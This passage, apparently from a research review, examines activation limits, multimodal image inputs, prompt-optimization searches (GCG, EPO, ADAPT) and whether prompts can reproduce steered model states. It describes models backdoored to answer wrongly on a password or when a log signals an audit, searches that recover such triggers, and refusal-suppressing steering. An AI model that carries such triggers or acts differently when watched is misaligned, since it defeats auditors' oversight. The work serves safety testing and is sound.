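The ceiling that normalization puts on a neuron's value doesn't get looser with depth, unlike ceilings found by tracking ranges through a deep network. Anyone with the weights can calculate it for a neuron in any layer, and it holds for every text, image or free embedding. It also holds under steering, because steering changes the residual stream before the next normalization, so it can't distinguish the states that prompts produce from those that steering produces. But if a tester overwrites a neuron's value with one above the ceiling, no input could have caused that value.

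An input below the ceiling can still be far above average. If $u$ points in a random direction, the neuron's input has a standard deviation of about 1 in this example, so the ceiling is about 72 standard deviations above the average. Reaching it would require the residual stream to line up exactly with the neuron's weights. For a neuron with random weights, the counting argument implies that the closest 12-token prompt would produce a state about 77 degrees from that ideal direction, which gives an input of about $72 \times \cos 77^\circ \approx 16$. The highest activation that Thompson and colleagues found in 60 searches for one Pythia-12B neuron was 10.2. The comparison is rough, because that neuron's weights are not random and may not have norm 1.

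Vision transformers have the same kind of ceiling. For ViT-B/16, whose vectors have 768 coordinates, it is about 28 for a neuron with weights of norm 1. Doubling the length of the residual stream vector leaves the next layer's input almost unchanged, so that layer responds almost entirely to the vector's direction. The older ResNets use batch normalization instead of layer normalization, and its scaling factors are fixed after training. In these networks, a stronger signal in one layer can keep producing a stronger signal in the next, and the limits on pixel brightness keep activations finite.

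An activation ratio measured in a convolutional network may therefore not hold even for a vision transformer. Ratios from vision transformers would be a better guide to language models, since the two kinds of model differ mostly in their input and training.

### Images as inputs to language models

Many language models now accept images, and in a common design the images bypass the token vocabulary. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) describes how a vision network turns patches of the image into vectors, which a small network called a projector converts to the width of the residual stream. The language model then processes them in the same sequence as the text embeddings. These image vectors need not match any token's embedding, and a slight change to a pixel changes them slightly. So someone who can only upload pictures can give the language model inputs that no text can supply.

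Choosing an image's pixels still gives less control than choosing the embeddings freely. PaliGemma-3B turns an image of 448 by 448 pixels into 1,024 vectors of 2,048 numbers each. The image has about 602,000 numbers and the vectors about 2.1 million, so images can control at most 29 percent of the dimensions. Ordinary images may control even less. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) found that about 40 percent of the image vectors it examined hardly depended on the image.

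Image vectors tend to be much longer than text embeddings. Li and colleagues measured both in four models, using 1,000 samples from standard image benchmarks:

| Model | Average length of image vectors | Average length of text embeddings | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 40.0 | 1.08 | 37 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL | 56.9 | 0.86 | 66 |
| KimiVL | 4.8 | 0.85 | 5.6 |
| GLM-4.1V | 4.6 | 0.80 | 5.7 |

Because of the normalization, this extra length doesn't raise the neurons' maximum activations, but it does make the vector harder for the layers to turn. If a layer adds an update of length 1 at a right angle to the current vector, a text vector of length 1 turns by 45 degrees, while an image vector of length 50 turns by only about 1 degree. Li and colleagues found that image vectors changed direction more slowly from layer to layer, especially in the two models with the largest length ratios. Length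 can't be the only cause, because in another model, Ovis 2.5, the image vectors were 46 times as long as the text embeddings but both turned at similar rates.

Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026), in *Process then Retrieve*, measured how far each of PaliGemma-3B's 18 layers moved image and text vectors. The average distance was similar for both in most layers, but much larger for text in the eighth and last layers. So although images start from unusual vectors in this model, the layers don't move them further than they move text.

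The researchers also replaced the image states in the last three layers with those from early layers. This barely changed the model's output, while the same replacement for text changed it drastically. They conclude that image representations undergo little or no transformation. The experiment is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the model may no longer use the image states in the last layers, and replacing them would then have little effect whatever they contained. The text replacement also covered the position from which the model predicts its answer, so its drastic effect is unsurprising.

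Image states look more or less unusual depending on which text states they are compared with. Krojer and colleagues recorded a language model's states for about three million captions and found the ones most similar to each image vector. Even before the first layer, image vectors most resembled text states from the middle layers, often layer 8 or 16. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, compared image and text states within the same layer. They trained only the projector, leaving the language model Gemma-2-2b-it unchanged, and then reconstructed image states with sparse autoencoders trained on text. The reconstructions were poor in early layers and did not match the quality of text reconstructions until around layer 18 of 26.

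These results are consistent with each other if an image gives the first layers states that text produces only later in the network. The early reconstruction errors may also come partly from the length of the image vectors, because Venhoff and colleagues measured squared error without dividing by length. But the autoencoders' descriptions of the image content also became accurate only around layer 18. So images seem to reach joint states in the early layers that are well outside the range of text, and the model gradually brings them closer to the states text produces.

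Individual neurons also respond differently to text and images. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes neurons that respond strongly to parts of images and negligibly to text, others that do the reverse, and some that respond to both. For an image-only neuron, the natural range measured on text would be close to zero, and an ordinary photograph would produce activations above it. A safety test that bases its limits on text alone may therefore exclude activations that users of a multimodal model produce every day.

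Continuous image inputs have limits too, because they hardly affect the neurons that respond only to text. *Line of Sight* (2025) found a similar separation between images and text when steering a model's image states. Vectors computed from pairs of image categories changed the model's descriptions, so that a farm scene steered toward "pizza" was described as a picnic, but vectors computed from text were ineffective. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) replaced the image in a prompt to PaliGemma 2 and kept the text the same. The average activation of the features under study fell by between 4 and 37 percent, depending on the type of feature and the replacement, so much of their activation evidently didn't depend on having the right image.

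Those measurements used photographs, blank images or random noise. In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) optimized images to produce chosen states inside the language model Gemma 3 4B. They recorded the model's activations for a word such as "Jupiter" and subtracted the average for 100 other words to get a direction for the concept. They then adjusted an image for 600 steps so that its activations in the same layer pointed in that direction. Finally, they gave GPT-5 the image and the concept's general category and asked what the image showed. For images optimized at layer 1, GPT-5 identified more than half of the animals and about 70 percent of the seasons. Some images contained text naming or describing the concept.

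At layers 15 and 20, recognition dropped to almost zero for most categories, perhaps only because the search failed. Recognition stayed high in the middle layers of another model, InternVL 3 8B. The successes are also limited evidence, because the search compared only directions, and recognition by GPT-5 doesn't measure how strongly an image activated the concept. Still, the experiment shows that gradients can guide a search from a state inside a language model back to the pixels. The difficulty of searching through tokens therefore protects a model that accepts images less than it protects a text-only model.

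## Activation maximization experiments on language models

Researchers have tried to maximize activations with text since at least 2018. The early methods blended words and often failed. Later methods swap real tokens and regularly produce higher activations than any text in a large collection does. Their results vary much more between attempts than results with images do.

### Early attempts with blended words

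Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, compared four ways of optimizing text for a small model trained on 566,435 image captions. One half of the model predicts the next word of a caption, and the other predicts visual features of the picture. Optimizing the embeddings freely and then projecting them onto real words performed worse than simply searching existing captions. The optimized vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.24 to the nearest word, where 1 means the same direction.

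The method that worked gives every word in the vocabulary a weight at each position and feeds the model the weighted average of the embeddings. Gradient ascent adjusts a score $s_v$ for each word $v$, and the weights are

$$p_v = \frac{e^{s_v/\tau}}{\sum_w e^{s_w/\tau}}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how concentrated the weights are. With only two words, scored 2 and 1, the weights are 73 and 27 percent at $\tau = 1$ but 99.995 and 0.005 percent at $\tau = 0.1$. Lowering $\tau$ during the search therefore turns a blend into a single word. The full method, called Gumbel-softmax, also adds random noise to the scores.

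Gumbel-softmax produced higher activations than the corpus search did, and the difference was highly significant in both halves of the model. These are some of the five-word texts that it found, with their activations:

| Unit | Best text in the corpus | Optimized text | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | pizza a sandwich and appetizers (48.4) | fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas (64.5) | 1.33 |
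| Aircraft | fighter jet flying in formation (31.3) | propelleor phrases jetliners treetops flight (37.8) | 1.21 |
| Next word "umbrella" | a woman sitting under an (13.3) | campbell lawn raincoat under an (17.5) | 1.32 |
| Next word "race" | finish line at a horse (9.5) | horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they (13.3) | 1.41 |

The two next-word units are logits, so the ratios between their values depend on an arbitrary zero point. The optimized texts are ungrammatical but mostly on topic. They also reveal responses that are not apparent from the corpus, such as the "race" unit responding to motorcycles as well as horses.

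Poerner and colleagues also raised the average activation of groups of neurons above what the corpus produced. This is weak evidence about joint states, because they had grouped neurons that already tend to be active together.

Bäuerle and Wexler (2020), in *What does BERT dream of?*, applied activation maximization to BERT, a transformer language model. They started each search from one of the ten corpus sentences that most activated the target neuron. In one successful run, the activation rose from 0.0436 to 0.0570. But many runs ended with a lower activation than the starting sentence had produced, even when the search could change only one word.

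The one-word case can be checked by trying every token in the vocabulary. For one neuron, the best token was "hands", but the search gave it a very low weight while still blending tokens and ended up choosing among three word fragments that barely activated the neuron. A token that contributes little to a blend may still work very well alone, and the search can't return to it once its weight is close to zero. Another neuron responded strongly to "for" but not to the tokens with the most similar embeddings, so those tokens couldn't guide the search to it.

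Bäuerle and Wexler had more success when they recorded the state of a whole layer for a real sentence and searched for text that reproduced that state. The search recovered most of the sentence from early layers but replaced more of the words in later ones, sometimes with related words such as "interests" for "duties". As with reconstructed images, the target was a state that some input was already known to produce.

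### Swapping one token at a time

Most later work builds on Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023 to find jailbreaks. It never leaves the set of real prompts. To maximize a unit's activation, it works as follows:

1. Start with a prompt, for example 12 random tokens.
2. Calculate the gradient at each position and use it to estimate how much every possible swap would change the activation.
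3. At each position, shortlist the tokens with the best estimates, for example the top 512.
4. Pick some swaps from the shortlist at random and run the model on each new prompt to measure its true activation.
5. Keep the best prompt and return to step 2.

Bad estimates slow the search, but they can't inflate the result, because the search measures every candidate directly and reports only activations that real prompts produce.

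Prompts from this search are usually gibberish. Thompson and colleagues therefore developed Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), which adds a reward for fluency. If $f(t)$ is the activation on a prompt $t$ with $n$ tokens, EPO maximizes

$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) + \frac{\lambda}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that a language model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. The average of $-\log p$ is the prompt's cross-entropy, which is low for predictable text. Excerpts of 12 tokens from the Pile, a large text collection, have an average cross-entropy of 3.7 and a standard deviation of 1.1, so Thompson and colleagues count prompts below 6 as ordinary.

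Like the roughness penalty for images, the fluency term in effect limits the search to prompts at least as fluent as the result. The best $\lambda$ differs between neurons, so EPO keeps eight prompts at once, each the best so far for a different $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 10. In every round, it makes 32 altered copies of each prompt. A run of 300 rounds tests 76,800 candidates and takes about 200 seconds on one graphics processor.

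A search that swaps one token at a time can miss an important word made of two tokens, because swapping in only one of them makes the prompt less fluent and may not raise the activation. To escape such dead ends, EPO discards all but one of its prompts every 30 rounds and builds up a new set.

### Neurons and random directions in Pythia-12B

The neuron that Thompson and colleagues studied most closely, in layer 10 of Pythia-12B, responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.". They compared optimized prompts with the 64 excerpts that activated it most in 500 million tokens of the Pile. At a cross-entropy of about 4, close to the average for real text, the optimized prompts reached activations 1 to 1.5 units above anything in the excerpts. A slightly more fluent prompt, ending in "so for example", reached 7.34. If the best prompts at a cross-entropy near 4 reach about 7.5, the activation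 ratio of optimized prompts to the top excerpt is roughly 1.2.

Some of the prompts that activate the neuron most strongly combine several triggers, as in "ie example, if", which is rare in text. Others contain misspellings such as "exmaple". Many prompts unrelated to examples also activate the neuron at levels below 5.

Requiring fluent text lowers the activation reached more for some neurons than for others. In single runs on six other neurons, one in layer 2 reached 6.7 with no limit on cross-entropy and 2.6 when cross-entropy had to stay below 4.6. One in layer 17 reached 3.6 without the limit and 3.0 with it.

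A random direction in the residual stream is a harder target because there is no reason to expect text about it. Thompson and colleagues drew 50 random directions in each of seven layers and measured how well the residual stream lined up with each one, in standard deviations of the values that 1,024 random prompts produced. They compared EPO with a scan of 100 million tokens of the Pile. EPO's prompts beat the scan when they could be gibberish, but did slightly worse when their cross-entropy had to stay below 6.

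That second result is stronger evidence about the search than about the model. The scan's excerpts are real text, and most real text meets the fluency limit, so EPO probably missed better fluent prompts.

EPO moved the residual stream in every layer, but much less in the middle ones. Middle layers may be harder to control. The difference may also come partly from measuring movement in standard deviations, because the same change is fewer standard deviations in a layer where the residual stream varies a lot across random prompts.

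### Sparse autoencoder latents

A neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so recent experiments mostly target sparse autoencoder latents. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) selected 205 latents from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. It tested EPO and two extensions designed to escape dead ends by changing several tokens at once. In EPO-Assist, GPT-4o, a 2024 chatbot model, regularly proposes new versions of the current prompts. In EPO-Inpainting, a second language model regularly rewrites the tokens that contribute least to the activation.

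All three methods found text that activated about 95 percent of latents more strongly than the best corpus examples did, counting only text with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. Thompson and colleagues used a stricter limit of 6. GPT-4o alone, given the corpus examples and a description of the latent, improved on those examples for only 17 percent of latents. The gains were largest for latents that respond to a wide variety of words. One of these seemed to detect present-day celebrities, judging by its corpus examples, but mentions of famous people from the past activated it more strongly.

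On the Gemma latents, the three methods reached average activation ratios between 3.1 and 3.8, far above the ratios in the vision experiments. These averages are hard to trust. Graham and colleagues divide by the highest activation in the corpus, so no corpus example should have a ratio above 1, but one had a ratio of 35. The recorded maximum must therefore be much too low for at least some latents, and a few such latents can raise the average a lot. This error doesn't affect the 95 percent figure, because the recorded maximum cancels out when two texts are compared on the same latent.

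Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025), in *ADAPT*, ran a larger comparison of four methods, GCG, EPO, BEAST and ADAPT, on Gemma 2 2B. They tested 486 latents, 81 from each of six layers, chosen to vary in how often they activate, how many different tokens activate them and how sharply they respond to single tokens. Most prompts had 10 tokens, and each search took about 80 seconds. BEAST uses no gradients. It builds a prompt by adding tokens to which the model assigns high probability, and keeps the best 128 versions at each step. ADAPT starts with a search like BEAST's, then mixes GCG's swaps with swaps drawn from the model's own predictions. It also develops three groups of prompts separately, so that variants of one early success don't replace all the other candidates.

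ADAPT had the best average activation ratio, or matched the best, in every layer. Among the older methods, GCG did best in the early layers and BEAST was slightly ahead in the last ones. ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70 percent of latents, than EPO on 79 percent and than BEAST on 84 percent. GCG and BEAST often failed on different latents, which explains why combining them helped.

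Cardoso and colleagues call a search successful if its prompt would rank among the top five dataset examples. A substantial share of these searches failed, especially with the older methods. Differences between the tests may explain the contrast with the 95 percent in *ContextBench*. Graham and colleagues picked latents by hand, used texts of up to 100 tokens and counted the highest activation anywhere in the text. Cardoso and colleagues counted only the activation at the last token and allowed each method at most 50 rounds.

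They also measured how much the gradient helps by trying many swaps from GCG's shortlist for 50 latents and recording which ones raised the activation. Tokens near the top of the shortlist were hardly more likely to help than tokens near the bottom, although they accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain. When they took swaps from the model's own predictions instead, many of the helpful tokens had poor gradient scores. So the gradient occasionally finds an excellent replacement, but it misses many good ones and is a much weaker guide than it is for images.

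### Strange prompts that people can still interpret

Unconstrained searches on standard image networks mostly produce noise, but Cardoso and colleagues found that the text prompts with the highest activations tended to be interpretable. Three raters, including one of the paper's authors, scored prompts for 60 latents from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the dataset examples). With plain GCG, which has no fluency term, the correlation between activation and score was 0.645, and prompts with an activation ratio above 1 were overwhelmingly interpretable. A fluency penalty made no significant difference to the scores, and strong penalties lowered the activations.

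One plausible reason is that changes to a ten-token prompt can't be as small as changes to an image. Thousands of pixel changes, each too small to notice, can together raise a unit's activation, but every token is a whole piece of text that appeared in the model's training data. A very high activation may therefore be hard to reach without including the words that the latent detects.

The contrast with images is less sharp than it looks, though. GCG's prompts are still gibberish as sentences, and they mix languages, scripts and punctuation. The raters could see an explanation of each latent, so they only had to recognize the pattern in the prompt. Borowski and colleagues showed that people can often do something similar with optimized images. Researchers also train sparse autoencoders to produce latents that people can interpret, while the neurons in most vision experiments weren't trained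 for that.

Even so, the ratings weaken the idea that activations beyond the natural range must be artefacts. For these latents, the prompts that produced such activations usually contained more of the concept, or a purer form of it, than any text in the dataset.

### Activating two latents together

A language model's units constrain one another, as an image network's do. Cardoso and colleagues tested this by optimizing prompts for two latents at the last token. Because a high sum can come from one latent alone, they combined the two activations $a$ and $b$ differently and maximized

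$$\left(a^{0.1} + b^{0.1}\right)^{10}.$$

If $a$ is 10 and $b$ is 0, this equals 10. If both are 5, the sum is the same, but this equals 5,120. The search therefore strongly favors inputs that activate both latents over inputs that push one of them higher.

For some pairs of latents, the search found a prompt that activated both. One latent responds to text about Marvel films and another to text about magnets, and the search found a prompt containing "Stark magnet", after the Marvel character Tony Stark. It also succeeded with the Marvel latent and one that responds to words like "bit", because a passage about Marvel can end in that word.

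Cardoso and colleagues suggest that other pairs failed because each latent responds to only a narrow set of tokens. If one latent activates only on the token "bit" and another only on "syn", no single token can activate both, though a prompt can still activate them at different positions. The search was short, so the failures alone don't prove that the joint state is unreachable, but the narrow token sets give good reason to think so in these cases. Editing the activations directly can easily switch on both latents at the same token.

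This test covers only two latents at a time, and it rewards activating both even if neither reaches the maximum it can reach alone. It still comes closer to testing free combination than the reconstruction and imitation experiments in vision do.

### A generator for a larger model

The largest model in these experiments is Qwen3.6-27B, with 27 billion parameters. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) replaces the separate search for each target with a generator that is trained once. The generator starts as a copy of the model. It receives a direction in the residual stream and writes a short text, which the original model then processes. The generator's reward is based on the highest cosine similarity between the direction and the original model's states at layer 42. After training, the generator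 needs only a few attempts to find text for a new direction.

In one test, the targets were the states that 400 unseen passages produced at their last token. The researchers subtracted the average state before computing cosine similarity, so that a component shared by all states would not inflate the scores. A single attempt by the generator reached a similarity of 0.80 on average, and the best of 64 attempts reached 0.87. The best match in 10 million tokens of web text reached 0.60. In a similar test, each doubling of the web text added about 0.025. If that trend continued, a corpus search would need roughly eight doublings, or 2.6 billion tokens, to match one attempt by the generator. GCG and EPO also did worse than the generator, despite using 82 and 280 times as much computing time per target as its 64 attempts.

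The original passage would score 1 in this test, so the remaining distance is due to the generator's failure. A similarity of 0.87 corresponds to an angle of about 30 degrees, which is easily large enough for the later layers to treat the two states differently.

The texts were also fluent. Another language model assigned them slightly higher probability than the original passages, although training included no reward for fluency. The generator started as a language model trained on real text, which probably keeps its output close to ordinary writing, much as an image generator keeps a search close to certain kinds of picture.

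Results on sparse autoencoder latents were more modest. For latents that the generator had not seen in training, at least one of eight texts activated the target 89 percent of the time and exceeded the highest activation in the corpus 30 percent of the time. This doesn't show that latents in larger models are harder to activate beyond their natural range, because the reward depends on the direction of a state and not on how strongly a latent responds. The generator also had only eight attempts per target, while EPO tests thousands of candidates.

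### Failing to find and failing to reach

A low activation can mean that no prompt does better or that the search missed the prompts that do. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO sixty times on the "example" neuron, with the same prompt length and permitted tokens but a different random start each time. The highest activation per run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Someone who ran the search once and got 2.4 might have concluded that prompts can't match ordinary text, although another prompt produced an activation about four times as high. In the vision experiments by Xiao and Kreiman, ten random starts typically agreed to within 10 percent.

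A better starting point helps only somewhat. Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG three times from the same prompt on each of 50 mostly difficult latents, and the results typically differed by 20 percent of the dataset maximum. Starting from text written by a language model beat starting from random tokens in 62 percent of cases.

Comparing search methods gives further evidence that they fall short of the highest activations prompts can produce. GCG has no fluency term, so a perfect version would reach activations at least as high as EPO's with prompts of the same length. In *ContextBench*, however, the average activation ratio over all outputs, fluent or not, was 2.2 for GCG and 3.3 for EPO on the Gemma latents. Even if these ratios are inflated, GCG evidently stopped well short of the maximum. Cardoso and colleagues gave GCG six independent prompts to optimize and got the reverse ranking, with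 GCG ahead of EPO on 63 percent of latents. The ranking depends on how each method allocates its computation, which would matter much less if both were close to the true maximum.

The clearest cases come from models trained to respond to a known input. Graham and colleagues trained versions of Gemma 2 2B to answer science questions wrongly whenever a password appeared, then used EPO to look for prompts that made wrong answers more likely. About 5 percent of the resulting prompts contained the password when it was "flower", but none did when it was "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower". The passwords do work, but part of a password has no effect, so the search gets no signal until every token is right. Even with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion two-token phrases to try.

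The generator for Qwen3.6-27B similarly misses some inputs. De Schamphelaere and colleagues attached small trained components to the model, each of which reads one direction in the residual stream and makes the model produce certain words when a trigger appears. They gave the generator each component's direction, with whichever sign worked better. When the trigger was a topic such as Norway or violins, 69 percent of the generator's texts named it. When the trigger was a three-digit code, none did, though a person could find the code by trying all 1,000 possibilities.

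So most of these results are limited by the search method, and the published maxima for text are probably further below the true maxima than those for images. Some activations are still unreachable because normalization limits their size, and some pairs of latents probably exclude each other. But showing that no prompt can reach a value requires a proof or an exhaustive check, which is practical only when very little can vary, as with one word in a BERT sentence.

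Choosing a better target can also make a failed search succeed. Graham and colleagues trained another model to give wrong answers when a system log indicated that it was being audited. With the wrong answers as its target, EPO found no prompts resembling these logs. The researchers then used example logs to find a direction in the model's activations that distinguishes the logs from other text, and ran EPO with that direction as the target. The new prompts were much closer to the real logs and made the model answer wrongly almost every time.

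## Whether any prompt produces the states that steering creates

A failed search for a prompt may have missed one that exists, but Mishra and colleagues prove that adding a steering vector almost certainly puts a language model into a state that no prompt produces exactly. This is the strongest case against applying the lesson from vision to text. It suggests that safety tests based on steering examine states that no user could cause, no matter how far unusual prompts can push single units.

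### Why different prompts give different states

The proof builds on *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025), which proves that two different prompts almost never leave a transformer language model in the same state at the last token. This holds even though normalization discards a vector's length and attention averages over many tokens.

Take two prompts $s$ and $s'$, and let $r(s; \theta)$ be the last-token state when the model has weights $\theta$. The prompts collide if

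$$h(\theta) = \lVert r(s; \theta) - r(s'; \theta) \rVert^2$$

equals zero. In most current transformers, $h$ is an analytic function of the weights, meaning that near every point it equals its own Taylor series. An analytic function that isn't zero everywhere can be zero only on a set without volume. For example, $x^2 + y^2 - 1$ is zero only on a circle, and a random point in the plane has probability zero of lying exactly on that circle. To show that collisions have probability zero, it is therefore enough to find a single setting of the weights for which the two prompts give different states.

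Nikolaou and colleagues construct such a setting by hand. For prompts that differ in their last token, they switch off every layer, so the state is just that token's embedding plus a marker for its position. For prompts that differ earlier, they set one attention head to copy information from the first differing token to the last position.

Training starts from random weights, which avoid the collisions with probability 1. The probability of a collision stays at zero after any fixed number of gradient descent steps, because each step is also an analytic map and can't map a region that has volume into one that has none. A model with a maximum prompt length accepts only finitely many prompts, so the result holds for all pairs of prompts at once.

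The proof assumes unlimited numerical precision and smooth activation functions such as GELU, which excludes ReLU because of its corner at zero. It also doesn't rule out deliberate collisions, such as those created by giving two tokens the same embedding. The result seems to hold in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of states from 100,000 prompts and found no collisions in any model they tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two states were 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 in the last. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, found no collisions with activations rounded to 8 bits and a small number with 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers.

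Because different prompts produce different states, someone who has the state at every position of one layer can recover the text. Nikolaou and colleagues do this with an algorithm called SipIt. It tries candidates for the first token until one produces the observed state, keeps that token, and moves on to the next. It uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first. On GPT-2 Small, SipIt recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without an error, in 28 seconds on average. Trying candidates in random order took more than an hour per prompt.

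### Why a steered state misses every prompt

Prompts thus produce a set of separate points in activation space, and Mishra and colleagues ask whether steering can move a model from one of these points to another. The simplest case is a random steering vector $v$ drawn from a continuous distribution. To move the model from one prompt's state $r$ to another prompt's state $r'$, $v$ must equal $r' - r$ exactly, which has probability zero. Because there are only countably many prompts, the probability that $v$ reaches any other prompt's state is also zero.

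Researchers rarely steer with random vectors, though. The usual recipe is to record a model's states on a set of prompts $D_+$ that show some behaviour and a set $D_-$ that don't, and then subtract one average from the other:

$$v(\theta) = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{x \in D_+} r(x; \theta) - \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{y \in D_-} r(y; \theta).$$

The weights now determine both the vector and the states, so the argument for random vectors no longer applies. But sums and averages of analytic functions are analytic, so the squared distance between the steered state and another prompt's state is an analytic function of the weights. Again, it is enough to find one setting of the weights that makes this distance nonzero.

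Mishra and colleagues construct such settings under a few assumptions. Each of the two sets must contain at least two prompts, the prompts must not all have the same length, and no position may have the same token in every prompt of a set. They consider these assumptions realistic, but chat templates add the same tokens to every message, so the last assumption fails if the recorded prompts include the template. This gap in the proof can probably be closed, because the template appears in both sets and its direct contribution cancels in the subtraction.

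An adversary could instead choose $v$ to be the difference between two prompts' states, so that steering one prompt reproduces the other's state at one position. Mishra and colleagues prove that adding the same vector at the next position almost surely does not produce a match there. A prompt could reproduce a whole run of steered states only if a new coincidence occurred at every position.

These theorems cover steering with one fixed vector, not every way of editing activations. If a tester replaces all of a layer's states with those recorded from another prompt of the same length, that prompt already produces the resulting states. The theorems also depend on limiting inputs to the vocabulary's embeddings. Jiang and Haghtalab proved that if the input embeddings can be any vectors, some input can produce any given state of the residual stream, including a steered one.

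### Attempts to turn steered states back into text

Mishra and colleagues also tested the claim on three chat models with about a billion parameters or fewer: Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B. They used one steering vector that suppresses refusals and one that gives the model a malicious persona, with ten prompts for each. SipIt recovered the prompts from unsteered states but failed at the first token every time with steered states, because no token in the vocabulary produced a state close to the target. When the researchers instead kept the nearest token at each position, they usually got the original prompt back, and the model answered it as it would without steering. A version of the Llama model with weights rounded to 4 bits gave similar results.

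The failure at the first token is weaker evidence than it may seem. The state at the first position depends only on the first token, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can produce only 100,000 different states there. Later positions can have vastly more, but SipIt never reaches them because it requires a prompt of the same length that matches the steered run from the start. An attacker would care about the state from which the model begins its answer, not the state at the first position.

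It is also unsurprising that the nearest prompt is usually the original. The original state $r$ lies at a distance of $\lVert v \rVert$ from the steered state $r + v$. Another prompt's state $r'$ is closer only if

$$v \cdot \frac{r' - r}{\lVert r' - r \rVert} > \frac{\lVert r' - r \rVert}{2},$$

that is, if $v$ reaches more than halfway towards $r'$. Suppose $v$ has length 5 and $r'$ is 8 away from $r$. Then the angle between $v$ and the direction of $r'$ has to be less than 37 degrees, and in a space with thousands of dimensions few states are likely to meet such a condition. Another prompt could share the part of the shift that changes the model's behaviour and still be further away overall.

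To test longer prompts, Mishra and colleagues placed up to 64 examples of the steered behaviour before the test prompt. They compared the model's states during the test prompt and response with the steered states. In the Llama model, the distance was smallest with no examples and grew as they added examples, although with 32 or 64 examples the model increasingly behaved as it did under steering. In the other models, the distance rose only slightly. The researchers conclude that examples and steering produce similar behaviour in different ways.

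That conclusion is plausible, but the distance reflects more than the mechanism. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that states differ whenever the preceding text differs, so the states in this experiment also carry information about the 64 examples. Much of the added distance may be unrelated to the behaviour. Measuring how far the examples moved the state along the steering vector would help separate the change related to the behaviour from the rest.

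### How close a prompt can come

Exact equality is a very strict standard. The theorems also apply to a steering vector a billionth of the usual length, which would have no noticeable effect. Under this standard, a small numerical error can make even a prompt's own state count as unreachable. Mishra and colleagues had to allow for such errors in their experiments, because processing several prompts in one batch slightly changes the activations. Digital images would also fail to match steered states exactly.

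One way to express how close a prompt comes to a steered state is the share of the shift that it reproduces. If $\tilde h = f_l(s) + v$ is the state after steering prompt $s$ at layer $l$, then for any other prompt $x$ this share is

$$1 - \frac{\lVert \tilde h - f_l(x) \rVert}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

The original prompt scores 0, and an exact match with the steered state would score 1. A prompt that moves the state further from the steered state scores below 0, as the long lists of examples did in the Llama model. The theorems rule out a score of exactly 1, but they allow both 0.01 and 0.99.

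A theorem that put some states out of reach by a definite margin would be stronger evidence. The review *When control meets large language models* (2026) describes one for the outputs of a single attention layer. If a user controls $k$ tokens, an output is unreachable whenever a quantity that depends on the output and the rest of the prompt exceeds $k$ times a constant. The margin therefore shrinks as the user controls more tokens, and the theorem sets no such limit for a whole model.

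*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026) tests approximate reach experimentally, using a steering vector that makes a model answer English prompts in German. Akar added the vector in four layers, at the template tokens between the user's message and the model's answer, and recorded the resulting states. Akar then used a version of GCG to search for 20 tokens that, when appended to the message, bring the model's unsteered states as close as possible to the recorded ones. The search used only the distance between states, not the model's answers.

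After 250 rounds, the texts were still some distance from the steered state, and that distance had hardly shrunk since round 100. But they made four models answer in German on 87 to 100 percent of 30 prompts. On one of these models, Gemma-2-2B, steering produced German answers on 90 percent of the prompts, the texts on 87 percent, and ordinary GCG, which optimized for an opening sentence in German, on only 37 percent. For this vector, a prompt can therefore have nearly all of steering's effect without reaching the steered state.

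Akar also ran the search with free embeddings, which came closer to the target states than real tokens did. These are the shares of prompts that two of the models answered in German:

| Model | Steering strength | Real tokens | Free embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 1 | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2 | 87% | 93% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1 | 80% | 93% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2 | 97% | 70% |

At strength 1, restricting the search to real tokens evidently limits its results. At strength 2, Qwen3-1.7B answered in German less often with free embeddings than with real tokens, because the free embeddings often led to an empty answer. Akar suspects that the vector was too strong for the model to function properly. If so, the real tokens did better because the state they produced remained some distance from the steered state, which gave the intended behaviour without the damage.

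Requiring a match at more positions made the task harder. Akar also placed the optimized text before the message, where it can influence the states at the message's tokens. Matching the states at only the template tokens produced German on 60 percent of prompts, but matching those at the message's tokens as well lowered this to 33 percent. SipIt requires a match at every position, which is stricter still.

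German is an easy case, since a user can ask for it. For a second behaviour, which safety training suppresses, the texts came about as close to their targets but were much less successful, partly because steering itself worked less well. Two behaviours in small models can't show how common such approximate matches are, but one success refutes the idea that prompts can never produce steered behaviour. Mishra and colleagues come close to that idea in a figure caption, where they conclude that "steered model behavior is not exhibited by any real prompt." Their theorems establish this only for the internal states.

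### Similar behaviour from different states

Whether a remaining gap matters depends on what the later layers do with it. Let $G$ be the part of the network after layer $l$. For a safety test, it is enough that some prompt $x$ makes

$$\lVert G(\tilde h) - G(f_l(x)) \rVert$$

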